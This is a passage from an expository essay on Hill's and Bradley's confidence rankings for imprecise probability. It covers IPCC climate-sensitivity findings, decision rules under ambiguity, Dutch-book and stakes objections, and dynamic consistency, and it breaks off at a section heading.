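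Unlike a single credal set, a ranking can describe Anna's attitude to her two urns. Every function in the smallest set gives black a probability of 1/2 for both urns. In a larger set, every function still gives 1/2 for the urn with a million draws, but the functions range from 1/4 to 3/4 for the urn with two draws. She therefore holds her credence about the million-draw urn with more confidence. If the smallest set contains exactly one function, Hill calls the ranking *centred* and the person who has it a Bayesian with confidence. That person has a precise credence in every claim, as an orthodox Bayesian requires, and a confidence grade for each.

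Bradley and colleagues sometimes describe a confidence level as confidence that the "true" probability function lies in the corresponding set. This raises again the question of what a true probability could be for a quantity like ECS, which has one fixed value. Hill avoids the question by defining confidence as how sure a person is of her own beliefs. A person can be more or less sure of a credence without thinking that it estimates anything.

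### Testing findings for consistency

To build a ranking from published findings, Bradley and colleagues sort the probability functions by the findings they satisfy. The set for high confidence contains every function that satisfies all the high-confidence findings. The set for medium confidence contains only those that also satisfy the medium-confidence findings. The medium set therefore lies inside the high set, and any claim held with high confidence is also held with medium confidence. The findings are consistent if the smallest set contains at least one function.

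Here are two invented functions for the 2013 findings:

| ECS | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1°C | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1–1.5°C | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1.5–4.5°C | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4.5–6°C | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Above 6°C | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Function A satisfies all three findings, so they are consistent. Function B satisfies both high-confidence findings but gives values above 6°C more probability than the medium-confidence finding allows, so it belongs to the high set only. If the IPCC had added, with low confidence, that ECS has at least a 40 per cent probability of exceeding 6°C, the findings would have failed the test, because no function can satisfy that finding and also put 66 per cent between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. Hill has a web tool that makes these checks and draws the resulting bounds for each confidence level.

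This test is lenient because the findings pass if a single function satisfies them all, whatever confidence levels the authors chose. It becomes stricter if each range is meant to be the narrowest that the authors can defend at that level. "Below 10 per cent, high confidence" would then be inconsistent with "below 33 per cent, medium confidence", because authors who can defend 10 per cent with high confidence can also defend it with medium confidence.

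### Precision and confidence in the ECS findings

Bradley and colleagues drew a small collection of probability curves for ECS that roughly fits the 2013 findings. Reading off the lowest and highest probabilities at each level gives these ranges:

| ECS | Medium confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1°C | 0–0.01 | 0–0.05 |
| Above 6°C | 0–0.1 | 0–0.2 |

(The preprint of their paper prints the high-confidence range for values below 1°C as "0−0.5" in one place. This appears to be a slip for 0–0.05, the figure it gives for the same curves a few sentences earlier.)

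Each row gives two answers to the same question, and the answer with more confidence is less precise. Authors can therefore raise their confidence by widening the range, without doing any research. At the limit, they can be completely confident that the probability is between 0 and 1.

The IPCC did not publish enough to fill in this table. Its findings imply, with high confidence, that ECS values above 6°C have a probability of at most 34 per cent. The figure of 20 per cent comes from the curves that Bradley and colleagues drew, and other curves that fit the findings equally well would give a different figure. A complete ranking requires judgements that the IPCC never made. The IPCC reported nothing about ECS at very high confidence.

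The same reasoning helps explain the medium confidence rating for the upper bound of 5°C in the Sixth Assessment Report. With high confidence, the report gives a probability of at least 66 per cent to values between 2.5°C and 4°C and about 5 per cent to values below 2°C. These findings allow a probability of up to 29 per cent for values above 5°C, but the IPCC gives those values about 5 per cent with medium confidence. On this account, the IPCC's remark that it could not rule out higher values means that some probability functions it still takes seriously give those values more than 5 per cent.

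Bradley and colleagues had found no case in which the IPCC gave two probabilities, at different confidence levels, for the same range of a quantity, but they recommend doing so where the evidence allows. Authors who report only one level have to choose between statements such as "likely, medium confidence" and "more likely than not, high confidence", and readers may assume that the published level is the right one for their own decisions. How much confidence a decision needs depends on what is at stake, and climate scientists are no better placed than others to judge that.

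### An order without magnitudes

A confidence ranking resembles a coarse second-order probability, because larger sets rank higher, just as a larger range is more likely to contain an unknown number. If it were only that, Woodbury's argument would apply, and one could average the ranking into a single probability.

But a ranking only puts its levels in order, so it has no numbers to average with. It can represent someone as more confident in one statement than in another, but not as twice as confident or only slightly more confident. Some earlier models did use numbers. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin gave each probability function a degree of "epistemic reliability" in 1982, and Robert Nau attached a numerical confidence to each probability statement in 1992. Hill describes a confidence ranking as what remains of such a model if you keep only the order of its numbers.

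Suppose the smallest set in a ranking contains only a probability of 0.10 for some event, and the next set runs from 0.05 to 0.30. An average over the wider set would be close to 0.10 if most of the weight were on 0.10, and close to 0.30 if most of it were near the top. The ranking doesn't determine the weights, so it doesn't determine the average. A person with this ranking still has a credence of 0.10, but she didn't get it by averaging over the wider set.

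Bradley and colleagues think this sparseness suits the IPCC, whose five confidence levels are also only ranked. They add that someone who struggles to give a precise probability for an event is unlikely to find it easier to give a precise weight to every probability function.

### Joining two statements

Rankings also treat conjunctions differently from second-order probabilities. If two statements are each true of every function in a set, so is their conjunction. Confidence in a conjunction therefore equals the lower of the confidence levels of its parts.

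A probability threshold works differently. In *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, Cooke (2014) asks what happens when a report combines several statements that each have high confidence. He criticizes a 2010 report by the US National Research Council, which based its main conclusion on six such statements about global warming. The report used the scale from the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, on which high confidence meant at least an 8 in 10 chance of being correct.

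Cooke's counterexample uses a random integer from 1 to 10. You can have high confidence that it is below 9 and high confidence that it is above 2, because eight of the ten numbers meet each condition. But only the six numbers from 3 to 8 meet both, so the chance that both statements are correct is 0.6. If six statements each have a 0.8 chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

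This is a sound objection to the old scale, where confidence was a probability of being correct. In a confidence ranking, Cooke's arithmetic applies to the probabilities and leaves the confidence alone. Bradley and colleagues imagine one group of authors reporting that low rainfall is likely and another that low temperatures are likely, both with high confidence. It follows, with high confidence, that each is likely. It does not follow that the combination is likely. If each has a probability of at least 66 per cent, the combination could have a probability as low as 32 per cent:

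0.66 + 0.66 − 1 = 0.32

The ranking therefore supports "at least 32 per cent, high confidence" for low rainfall together with low temperatures. Someone who combines findings in this way gets a weaker probability statement with the same level of confidence.

Bradley and colleagues accept that some people will find this implausible. A conjunction may well have as much support as its weaker part when the same evidence supports both. But it is harder to believe that someone with high confidence in each of 500 findings, from dozens of separate teams, should have equally high confidence that all 500 are right. A defender can reply that confidence is not a probability of being right, so it need not shrink as the list grows. Whether that reply works depends on what a level of confidence measures.

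### Making "high confidence" mean the same thing

Combining findings from two teams also requires both teams to mean the same thing by "high confidence". In 2017, Bradley and colleagues called for a scale that would give confidence a common standard, as the standard metre in Paris did for length, and Hill proposed one in 2019.

His model is a familiar way of comparing credences. Suppose Ann and Bob each consider an event exactly as probable as drawing a red ball from an urn with 5 red balls and 15 blue ones. They then have the same credence in the event, 0.25, if both have a credence of 0.25 in drawing red. Lewis's Principal Principle guarantees this by requiring anyone who knows an event's chance, and nothing else relevant, to adopt that chance as a credence.

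Hill's scale for confidence uses urns that differ in the amount of evidence about them but not in its direction. Each urn contains 20 balls, all red or blue in unknown proportion. Someone has drawn 2*n* balls with replacement, and exactly *n* were red. The evidence that the next ball has at least a 40 per cent probability of being red grows with *n*, though the proportion of red draws is always one half. A person's level of confidence corresponds to the smallest *n* for which she holds that probability statement at that level. Ann and Bob mean different things by "high confidence" if hers corresponds to *n* = 50 and his to *n* = 5.

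The scale depends on a new version of the Principal Principle. If a person's only information objectively gives one probability statement more weight of evidence than another, she should hold the first with more confidence. This is plausible for Hill's urns, where everyone can agree that 100 draws are more evidence than 10.

An IPCC author would have to judge that the evidence from ancient climates supports a finding about as firmly as, say, 40 draws support the statement about the urn. She would also have to convert disagreement between studies into a number of draws. Hill has a web tool for eliciting such comparisons, but two people using the same scale could still place the same evidence at different points on it.

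Other scales are possible, and Hill leaves open whether all of them would be comparable. He mentions that they would be if the weight of evidence for a statement were its probability after conditioning a uniform prior on the draws. For his urns, a 40 per cent probability of red requires at least 8 red balls out of 20. If every composition of the urn starts out equally probable, the results are:

| Draws | Red draws | Probability of at least 8 red balls |
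|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.996 |

This would settle the problem of comparing scales, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule for conjunctions. Suppose there are ten separate urns, and 5 of 10 draws from each were red. Under the ranking, a person should be as confident that red has a probability of at least 40 per cent in all ten urns as that it does in any one of them. But the probability that an urn contains at least 8 red balls is 0.81, so the probability that all ten do is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12 per cent. Hill therefore needs a measure of weight that is not a second-order probability. The number of draws per urn would work, since it is 10 however many urns there are, but the evidence about ECS has no draws to count.

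### Combining experts who know different things

Once two people's confidence levels are comparable, Hill can use them to combine opinions. Laura gives a probability of 0.9 that a rise in interest rates will have a limited effect on the labour market, and 0.1 that it will have a limited effect on real estate. Ray's probabilities are the reverse. Each gives 0.09 to a limited effect on both markets. Averaging with equal weights gives 0.5 for each market and 0.09 for both together.

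Laura and Ray agree on 0.09 for opposite reasons. If Laura is an expert on labour and Ray on real estate, a better summary would rely on each for their own subject. Hill's method gives beliefs more weight in the group's opinion when they are held with more confidence. If, for illustration, each expert counts nine times as much as the other on their own subject, the group's probability is 0.82 for each market, and so at least 0.64 for both together, a figure that neither expert's probabilities could justify alone.

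However, saying that Laura's opinion counts nine times as much as Ray's requires magnitudes as well as an order. Hill's general method can combine confidence levels by taking the highest or the lowest, which requires only an order, but the averaging version uses numbers. A confidence report limited to "low", "medium" and "high" would not supply those numbers.

### Learning from surprises

Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, proposes that people who learn something should keep the conditional beliefs they are more confident in and give up only those they are less confident in. At each confidence level, the rule removes the probability functions that gave too low a probability to what happened, and conditions the rest on what happened. If no function remains at a level, people keep only the beliefs they hold at higher levels.

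In Hill's example, someone is about to watch 100 tosses of a coin. She believes that the coin is fair and that its bias will not change, but she is more confident that it will not change than that it is fair. Then 75 of the tosses land heads. A fair coin had a probability of only about 2 in 10 million of producing exactly that number. With Hill's illustrative thresholds, her beliefs change as follows:

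| Confidence | Belief before the tosses | Lowest probability allowed for 75 heads | Probability of heads on the next toss, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Fair, never changes | 0.10 | About 0.70–0.80 |
| Medium | Any bias, never changes | 0.05 | About 0.70–0.80 |
| High | Any bias, may change after 100 tosses | 0.01 | 0–1 |

At the medium level, only the functions with a bias between about 0.70 and 0.80 pass the test. At the low level, the only function fails, so she adopts the medium-level beliefs. She no longer believes that the coin is fair, but she still believes that it doesn't change. If she had been more confident that it would be fair on the next toss, she could have kept that belief and concluded that the coin had changed.

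An orthodox Bayesian who was certain that the coin was fair would still have a credence of 1/2 in heads on the next toss. But few Bayesians would be certain. One who had given even a little credence to other biases would also end up with a credence near 0.75, without needing a confidence ranking.

Hill's rule helps more when people start from ignorance. Suppose someone has a single set of probability functions, one for each constant bias from 0 to 1. If she conditions every function, belief inertia keeps her range for heads on the next toss at 0 to 1. If she keeps only the function that best predicted the result, her probability jumps to exactly 0.75 after 75 heads in 100 tosses, and would have jumped to 1 after a single head. Hill's rule can produce a ranking that includes both answers, with 0 to 1 at the highest confidence level, exactly 0.75 at the lowest, and ranges such as 0.70 to 0.80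 in between. The rule develops in detail the repair for belief inertia that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions.

The thresholds are chosen, like significance levels in statistics, and a higher one leads to bolder conclusions from the same data. Which hypotheses a threshold eliminates also depends on how one describes the data. On the best hypothesis, the probability of 75 heads in 100 tosses is about 0.09, but the probability of the exact order in which the heads and tails fell is around 4 in 10²⁵. If the data are described by that order, a threshold of 0.05 would eliminate every hypothesis of constant bias. Hill suggests in a footnote that ratios, which compare each function's prediction with the others', would be more reasonable.

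Conditioning is a special case of the rule. If a person is maximally confident in a conditional probability, she keeps it whatever she learns. If she is maximally confident in all of them, her ranking contains a single probability function and she is an orthodox Bayesian. Otherwise, she may abandon some of her conditional probabilities, so after a surprise she may no longer want to make the bets she had planned based on them.

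Hill thinks this is sometimes right. If 10,000 tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails, ending with tails, most people would expect heads on the next toss. But a Bayesian who assumed from the start that the tosses were independent, given the coin's bias, still has a credence of 1/2 in heads. In Hill's model, a person can treat the tosses as independent at moderate levels of confidence but allow for patterns at the highest level, and the surprise makes her fall back on the more cautious beliefs. The Bayesian can reply that she should have given alternation some small credence at the start, and then 10,000 tosses would have convinced her. That reply is correct for this pattern, but nobody can list in advance every pattern that might turn up.

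Bradley (2015), in a draft of *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, starts his general theory from such limits. He considers Bayesian decision theory essentially correct for someone who has reached a precise judgement about everything relevant to a decision and has worked out all the implications, a state he calls "opinionated equilibrium". People are rarely in that state. In the published book (2017), Bradley defends a form of imprecise probability for them and raises several problems for it. He argues in the final chapter that solving these problems requires confidence, both for revising beliefs and for making decisions. He also applies confidence to values, since someone choosing a climate policy may be as unsure of what to want as of what to believe.

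## Decisions that demand more confidence when more is at stake

Suppose Anna has to bet on one ball today and will never see another draw from either urn. The resilience of her credences can't matter to her now, because she has nothing left to learn. Many people in her position would still rather bet on the urn with a million draws. A lower probability of black in the two-draw urn can't explain this preference if they would also rather bet on white from the million-draw urn. They would then need credences below 1/2 in both black and white for the same ball from the two-draw urn, but those credences must add up to 1. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), who survey such choices, note that these choices conflict with the hypothesis that subjective probabilities can represent people's beliefs.

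An orthodox Bayesian considers the preference a mistake, but similar preferences are easier to sympathise with when the decision matters. Hill imagines a doctor whose credence is 2/3 that each of two patients has a disease requiring invasive treatment. One patient's tests all agree, while the other's conflict. Expected utility theory requires the same recommendation for both patients if no further test is available. Hill thinks the doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the patient whose tests conflict. A decision rule that allows this has to use more than the credence of 2/3.

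### Four ways to value the same bet

Suppose each bet yields 100 units of utility if the ball is black and nothing otherwise. Measuring the prize in utility leaves out ordinary risk aversion. For the million-draw urn, every probability function that Anna takes seriously gives black 1/2, so the bet is worth 50 under all the rules below. For the two-draw urn, suppose she takes seriously functions that give black 1/4 and 3/4, and weights them equally if a rule requires weights.

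Confidence-weighted expected utility, which collapses into a single averaged probability, also values the two-draw bet at 50 (0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 75). The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji prevent the collapse in their *smooth ambiguity model* by transforming each expected utility before averaging. Bradley and colleagues state it as

V(*f*) = Σ αᵢ × φ(EU_*p*ᵢ(*f*))

where the αᵢ are again the weights and φ expresses the person's attitude to uncertainty. If φ is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly, spread-out expected utilities lower the value of the bet. With the square root as φ, the two-draw bet scores (√25 + √75)/2, or 6.83, the same as a certain 46.7 units. Anna would therefore prefer the million-draw urn.

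A 20 per cent chance of having a 50 per cent chance of a prize is normally the same as a 10 per cent chance of the prize, but oddly the model can give them different values. Suppose Anna puts 20 per cent weight on a probability function that gives her a 50 per cent chance of winning 100 units, and the rest on functions that give her no chance. With the square root as φ, this prospect is worth only 2 units to her, while a known 10 per cent chance of 100 units is worth 10. Hill asks why someone who can form precise second-order probabilities, and so can multiply them out, would not use the result.

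Maximin expected utility uses no weights at all:

V(*f*) = min EU_*p*(*f*), over every *p* in the set *C*

The bet on the two-draw urn is then worth 25. But *C* is hard to choose. If it includes every function that the evidence has not ruled out, the lowest expected value is close to zero even for the urn that Anna knows extremely well, because a million draws that include both colours strictly rule out only an urn that is all black or all white.

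Gärdenfors and Sahlin, whose measure of "epistemic reliability" was a forerunner of the confidence ranking, drop the functions that are not reliable enough. If ρ(*p*) is the reliability of a function and ρ₀ is a threshold, their set is

*C* = {*p* : ρ(*p*) ≥ ρ₀}

and they apply maximin to it. Bradley and colleagues list this among the rules that need numerical confidence. However, Hill notes that Gärdenfors and Sahlin themselves said they needed only the order, and this seems right, because the rule never adds or multiplies the reliabilities. It only has to separate the functions above the threshold from those below.

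| Rule | Value of the two-draw bet | Information needed about confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted expected utility | 50 | A numerical weight for each function |
| Smooth ambiguity, with φ a square root | 46.7 | A numerical weight for each function |
| Maximin | 25 | Which functions belong to the set |
| Gärdenfors and Sahlin, if 1/4 and 3/4 pass | 25 | An order of functions and a threshold |

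Someone who has only grades such as "medium" and "high" can use the last two rules, but neither explains where to put the boundary.

### Letting the stakes choose the set

Hill's answer is that the boundary should depend on the decision. His maxim is that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a person needs in a belief before relying on it. A rule called the *cautiousness coefficient*, written *D*, matches each option to one of the nested sets in her confidence ranking, with larger sets for higher stakes. She then applies an existing rule for choosing with a set of probabilities. If that rule is maximin, an option's value is

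V(*f*) = min EU_*p*(*f*), over every *p* in *D*(*f*)

Hill applies this to the two urns. At low stakes, Anna uses the smallest set in her ranking and is indifferent between the urns. At high stakes, she uses the larger set, which has a range of 1/4 to 3/4 for the two-draw urn. If a prize of 100 units counts as high stakes for her, she values the bet on the two-draw urn at 25 and the bet on the urn she knows more about at 50, so she chooses the second bet. Someone with the same beliefs but less caution might treat 100 units as low stakes and remain indifferent.

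With the *unanimity* rule, she prefers *f* to *g* only if

EU_*p*(*f*) > EU_*p*(*g*) for every *p* in *D*(*f*, *g*)

This rule gives a different result for the urns. At high stakes, some functions value the two-draw bet at 75 and others at 25, so neither bet is better on every function. She then has no preference and needs some other way to decide. Hill's proposal is therefore a family of rules, only some of which produce the preference Ellsberg described.

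Bradley and colleagues illustrate the importance of stakes by comparing riding a bus without a ticket with building a nuclear plant near a town. Both have a small and imprecise probability of going wrong. Suppose the best estimate is 0.5 per cent in each case, but the decision-maker can say with high confidence only that the probability is at most 5 per cent. Suppose also that everything about the plant is 100,000 times as important:

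| | Bus | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if it goes well | 1 | 100,000 |
| Utility if it goes badly | −50 | −5,000,000 |
| Expected utility at 0.5 per cent | 0.745 | 74,500 |
| Expected utility at 5 per cent | −1.55 | −155,000 |

The probabilities and utilities are invented. Doing neither has a utility of 0. An orthodox Bayesian with a credence of 0.5 per cent takes the bus and builds the plant. Someone who applies maximin to the whole range does neither. Multiplying every utility by the same number can't change either person's choice. Hill's rule allows someone to take the bus based on the best estimate but refuse to build the plant.

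The Bayesian will object that a utility of −5,000,000 already includes everything bad about a nuclear accident, so extra caution counts the harm twice. Hill defends the maxim by comparing beliefs to tools, which should suit the size of the job, as a hammer suits a bookcase and a wrecking ball a building. The comparison is a good reason to gather more evidence before an important decision, as a Bayesian would agree. It is a weaker reason to set a belief aside once there is no more evidence to gather, because the decision-maker must still act on something. Maximin has her act as if the probability of an accident were 5 per cent, though she is highly confident only that it is no higher than that.

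It also matters that doing nothing is safe in this example. If the town would otherwise burn coal, and the harm from coal is just as uncertain, relying only on high-confidence beliefs could make both options look terrible. In that case, we couldn't say in advance which option is more cautious, and the choice would depend on which has the less bad worst case.

### Separating what experts believe from how cautious to be

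Even if an orthodox Bayesian rejects the maxim, the rule is attractive in practice for public decisions. In expected utility theory, scientists can supply the probabilities and policymakers the utilities. Maximin with a single set of probabilities makes this division less clear. Hill imagines Ann and Bob evaluating a $1 billion bet on black from an urn that contains only black and white balls in an unknown mixture. Ann uses a range of 0 to 1 for the probability of black, and Bob uses 1/4 to 3/4. Bob might believe more about the urn than Ann does, or he might just be less cautious, and we can't tell which from the two sets.

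A confidence ranking can show whether Ann and Bob differ in their beliefs or only in their caution. If both ranges appear in both people's rankings, they have the same beliefs, but Bob is willing to rely on less secure ones for a bigger bet. If Bob's range is missing from Ann's ranking, their beliefs differ. Hill concludes that experts should supply the confidence ranking and policymakers should choose the cautiousness coefficient, so that experts need not decide for others how to trade precision against confidence.

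The smooth ambiguity model is also meant to separate beliefs, represented by the weights, from attitudes, represented by φ. Marinacci defends it by arguing that people may reasonably treat randomness in the world differently from ignorance about how the world works. Hill replies with the example of a policymaker whose experts might give her the same probability distribution in three situations. They might be very confident in it because they fully understand a random process. They might be just as confident in it as a description of their own ignorance about a process that isn't random. Or they might have no confidence in any distribution and give this one only because she insisted. The model lets her treat the first situation differently from the second, although the experts are equally confident in both. But it makes her treat the second and third the same, although they differ in the experts'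 confidence, which is what should matter to her.

In Hill's 2025 slides, the policymaker has a second value judgement to make. After the stakes have selected a set, she may weigh its lowest and highest expected utilities:

V(*f*) = α × min EU_*p*(*f*) + (1 − α) × max EU_*p*(*f*)

Maximin is the case where α = 1. Hill distinguishes the prudence expressed by α from the willingness to risk big decisions on fragile beliefs, which the cautiousness coefficient expresses. At high stakes, the formula values Anna's two-draw bet at 75 − 50α. If α is 0.5, the bet is worth 50 and she is indifferent between the urns, however high the stakes. Raising the required confidence only widens the range of values, so she will avoid the urn she knows less about only if she also gives more weight to the bottom of the range than to the top.

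### A thousand small bets

Hill proves that people who price bets differently at different stakes are safe from a standard Dutch book. His proof drops the usual assumptions that a person buys and sells at one price and accepts the same odds at all stakes. It requires only that a person who accepts a given proportion of the prize as a price at high stakes also accepts it at low stakes. In an example adapted from Hill, Anna knows only that at least 10 of an urn's 100 balls are black and that one of two draws was black. She might pay no more than $1 million for a ticket worth $10 million if the next ball is black, but could still reasonably pay much more than 10 cents if the ticket were worth $1.

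The proof relies on the sets in a ranking being nested, which means at least one probability function belongs to all of them. Whatever the stakes, Anna never pays more for a ticket than its lowest expected value across one of these sets. So no ticket she buys costs more than its expected value under that shared function, and neither does any collection of them. But a collection certain to lose money would cost more than its expected value under every probability function, so it can't consist entirely of tickets she is willing to buy at these prices.

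This leaves a problem with bundles. Suppose Anna's utility is proportional to money, and someone offers her a ticket for 40p that pays £1 if the next ball from the two-draw urn is black. The stakes are low, so she uses a probability of 1/2, expects to gain 10p and buys it. The seller keeps offering her tickets on the same ball, one at a time, until she has bought 1,000 for £400. If the seller had offered the same 1,000 tickets as a bundle, the stakes would have been high, so she would have used a probability of 1/4, valued the bundle at £250 and refused to pay £400 for it.

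She can now lose money for certain. If she considers her tickets together, she values them at £250 under maximin, so she will accept £260 for them all. She has then spent £400 and received £260, a loss of £140 whatever colour comes up. An orthodox Bayesian with a credence of 1/2 would have bought the tickets and refused to sell them all for less than £500. Someone who applied maximin to the 1/4 to 3/4 range at all stakes would never have bought the first ticket.

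This doesn't contradict Hill's theorem, which assumes that a person prices each ticket without considering what she already owns. The theorem's Packaging condition covers combined bets, but it scales them back to the same stakes as their parts, so it doesn't apply to a bundle a thousand times bigger. The unanimity rule gives Anna some protection, since it doesn't require her to sell for £260 when selling is no better than keeping the tickets on at least one function. But it would still have required her to buy each ticket without requiring her to buy the bundle.

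Her best defence is to consider each new ticket together with the ones she has. The five-hundredth ticket then raises her possible winnings from £499 to £500, and at some point the total becomes large enough that she stops buying. But if she always has to count her existing exposure, few of her decisions will be small. A government would also have to notice when a thousand towns had each sized their storm drains using the same low-confidence rainfall forecast.

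Insurers already think in this way. In *Making Confident Decisions with Model Ensembles* (2021), the philosophers Joe Roussos, Richard Bradley and Roman Frigg apply a version of the confidence approach to an insurer that must set prices using hurricane models that disagree. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the best-supported model gives a 4 per cent chance that a major hurricane will hit a stretch of coast this year, and that other models the insurer takes seriously go up to 9 per cent. A policy pays £100,000 if the hurricane comes:

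| | Probability used | Expected claims |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, at low stakes | 4% | £4,000 |
| 1,000 policies, priced one at a time | 4% | £4 million |
| 1,000 policies, considered together | 9% | £9 million |

All the houses are on the same coast, so one storm would trigger every policy and cost the insurer £100 million. If the insurer charges each customer only £4,000, it collects £5 million less than it would require for the whole portfolio. An insurer that follows Hill's rule should therefore work out the stakes from the whole portfolio and divide the resulting premium among the policies.

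### How to measure the stakes

So far "high stakes" has meant a large prize. In the proof about Dutch books, Hill defines the stakes of a bet as its largest possible gain or loss, which is convenient but sometimes gives strange results. For example, suppose a ticket pays £1,001 if the ball is black and £1,000 if it is white. Only £1 depends on the ball, but the largest payoff is £1,001, so Anna may treat the ticket as high-stakes and value it at £1,000.25. She would value £1,000 in cash plus a separate £1 ticket on black at £1,000.50. Measuring the stakes by the difference between the best and worst payoffs would remove this discrepancy.

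Demanding more confidence when more is at stake creates a serious problem, because it can lead someone to prefer the worse of two bets. Suppose Anna treats prizes up to £100 as low stakes and larger prizes as high stakes. A ticket that pays £100 if the next ball from the two-draw urn is black is worth £50 to her, because she uses a probability of 1/2. A ticket that pays £150 if the same ball is black is worth only £37.50, because she now uses a probability of 1/4. She therefore prefers the £100 ticket, although the other pays more if the ball is black and the same if it is white.

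Such a preference violates *dominance*, the principle that one option is better than another if it is never worse and sometimes better. Few principles of choice are more widely accepted. In his 2025 slides, Hill assumes a version of it for the maximin form of his theory, but only for options with the same stakes. This restriction permits preferences of this kind.

Anna can avoid the problem if her caution grows slowly enough. For simple tickets like these, the lowest probability multiplied by the prize must never fall as the prize rises. If she uses 1/2 for a £100 prize, she must use at least 1/3 for a £150 prize, which keeps the ticket's value at £50 or more. But the maxim that higher stakes require more confidence doesn't include this limit.

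Another solution is to use one set of probability functions for the whole choice. The unanimity rule in Hill's slides does this by taking the larger of the two options' sets. The £150 ticket is then better according to every function in that set, as long as they all give black some probability. The drawback is that Anna may rely on a belief when comparing two low-stakes options but set it aside when one of the options has high stakes. Hill therefore weakens the rule that preferences must be transitive, so that preferring *h* to *g* and *g* to *f* doesn't always commit her to preferring *h* to *f*. The result also depends on which options count as part of the same choice, and the thousand tickets show how much difference that can make.

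### Choosing before and after the news

Another objection applies to anyone who defends the Ellsberg preferences, even if the stakes never change. In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that Anna can protect herself against an unknown urn by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. If the urn's probability of black is *p*, her probability of winning is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is 1/2 whatever *p* is. Before the toss, she should value this plan at 50 even by maximin. If the toss results in a bet on black, the bet's maximin value is 25, so she would trade it for 30 units, although she knew before the toss that she would end up betting on one colour or the other.

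Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, discusses a similar problem for an investor in a drug company. The company's only product will perform regularly, well or badly. She has solid evidence that the probability of regular performance is 1/3, but doesn't know how the other 2/3 divides between good and bad. She can take positions that pay $10 million in the following cases:

| Position pays if performance is | Range of probabilities | Lowest expected payoff |
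|---|---|---|
| Regular or bad | 1/3 to 1 | $3.33 million |
| Good or bad | exactly 2/3 | $6.67 million |
| Regular | exactly 1/3 | $3.33 million |
| Good | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |

By maximin she prefers "good or bad" to "regular or bad", and "regular" to "good". These are Ellsberg's preferences in a business setting.

Suppose the company will announce only whether performance is bad, and the investor can choose between "regular or bad" and "good or bad" after the announcement. If performance is bad, both positions pay. If it isn't, the probability of regular performance now ranges from 1/3 to 1 and that of good performance from 0 to 2/3, so she will choose "regular or bad". She can foresee this, so waiting for the announcement is equivalent to holding "regular or bad", which is worth $3.33 million to her today, while choosing now would give her $6.67 million. She should therefore be willing to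 pay up to $3.33 million to avoid hearing the announcement before she chooses, which is an instance of the aversion to information that Elga noted in maximin.

She could instead resolve to keep "good or bad" whatever she hears. But after learning that performance isn't bad, she would be choosing a bet on good performance over a bet on regular performance, when she would choose the opposite if she faced the same prospects for the first time. Her only reason would be the $10 million she would have received if performance had been bad.

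Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to aversion to information and sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs, which most economists would consider absurd or irrational. They think people make these choices because they have learned to be wary when someone else may have manipulated the odds, and misapply that habit in experiments. This is plausible for a stranger's urn, but less so for climate science, where no opponent chose the value of ECS. In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledge that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

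Hill replies that the argument assumes too much about what the investor expects to hear. She might think that the company could also report whether performance was good, publish all its results or announce nothing. Her choice today is then a plan for several possible reports, and she might prefer one position after some of them and the other after the rest, so her preference today doesn't have to match the one she would have after hearing only "not bad". Hill also argues that critics miscalculate the value of information, and that someone like the investor will refuse it only if accepting it would mean losing other information she had expected to receive, in which case it isn't really free.

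This works well if she is unsure what the company will say. But suppose she is certain it will say only whether performance is bad. Hill proves that she is then consistent only if her beliefs have a special form, and that beliefs of that form do not produce Ellsberg's preferences. Roughly, every probability she allows for bad performance must be compatible with every probability she allows for regular performance given that it isn't bad. If she keeps the ranges above, 0 to 2/3 and 1/3 to 1, the probability of regular performance could be anything from 1/9 to 1, even though she had solid evidence that it was 1/3. She can keep that figure only by making both of the other probabilities precise, which turns her into an orthodox Bayesian. Hill has shown that she can be consistent, but in this case only by ignoring some good evidence or claiming knowledge she doesn't have.

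In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose before and after a signal in a variation of the three-colour urn. Most of those who were neutral towards ambiguity chose consistently over time and ignored outcomes that could no longer happen, as orthodox Bayesians would. Most of those who disliked ambiguity violated at least one of these principles, and they were more likely to violate consistency. This doesn't establish which principle is right, but it suggests that the conflict arises in people's actual choices as well as in theory.

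Hill's second defence is that the Bayesian's difficulties with severe uncertainty may outweigh any advantage in choices over time. He argues that anyone who already uses sets of probabilities has accepted that trade-off, and so has no further reason to reject his theory. In the 2025 slides, Hill refers readers to the 2020 paper for the dynamic objections and presents stakes-independence as the basic issue between his approach and a fixed set of probabilities. He sees no good argument that rational people must bet at the same odds whatever the size of the bet. The example of Anna's thousand tickets is such an argument, and the 2020 paper doesn't answer it, because that paper is about how preferences should respond to news. Anna received no news between buying the tickets for £400 and selling them for £260, and only the number of tickets she considered at once changed.

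## Whether the IPCC could use such a ranking: the objection from total evidence and the record of practice

Hill's decision rule needs a confidence ranking, which the IPCC's authors would have to supply for climate policy. The philosopher Margherita Harris argues in *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* that they could not do so coherently. She is criticizing *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* (Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, 2018), a short version of the ranking proposal written for climate scientists. Harris had already objected in a doctoral thesis that "confidence" and "likelihood" lack a valid interpretation that fits the IPCC's own guidance.

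She asks what the probability functions in the proposal's nested sets describe. They could be estimates of physical chances or credences that the authors might reasonably have. She thinks the IPCC can't use the proposal on either reading.

### If likelihoods estimate physical chances

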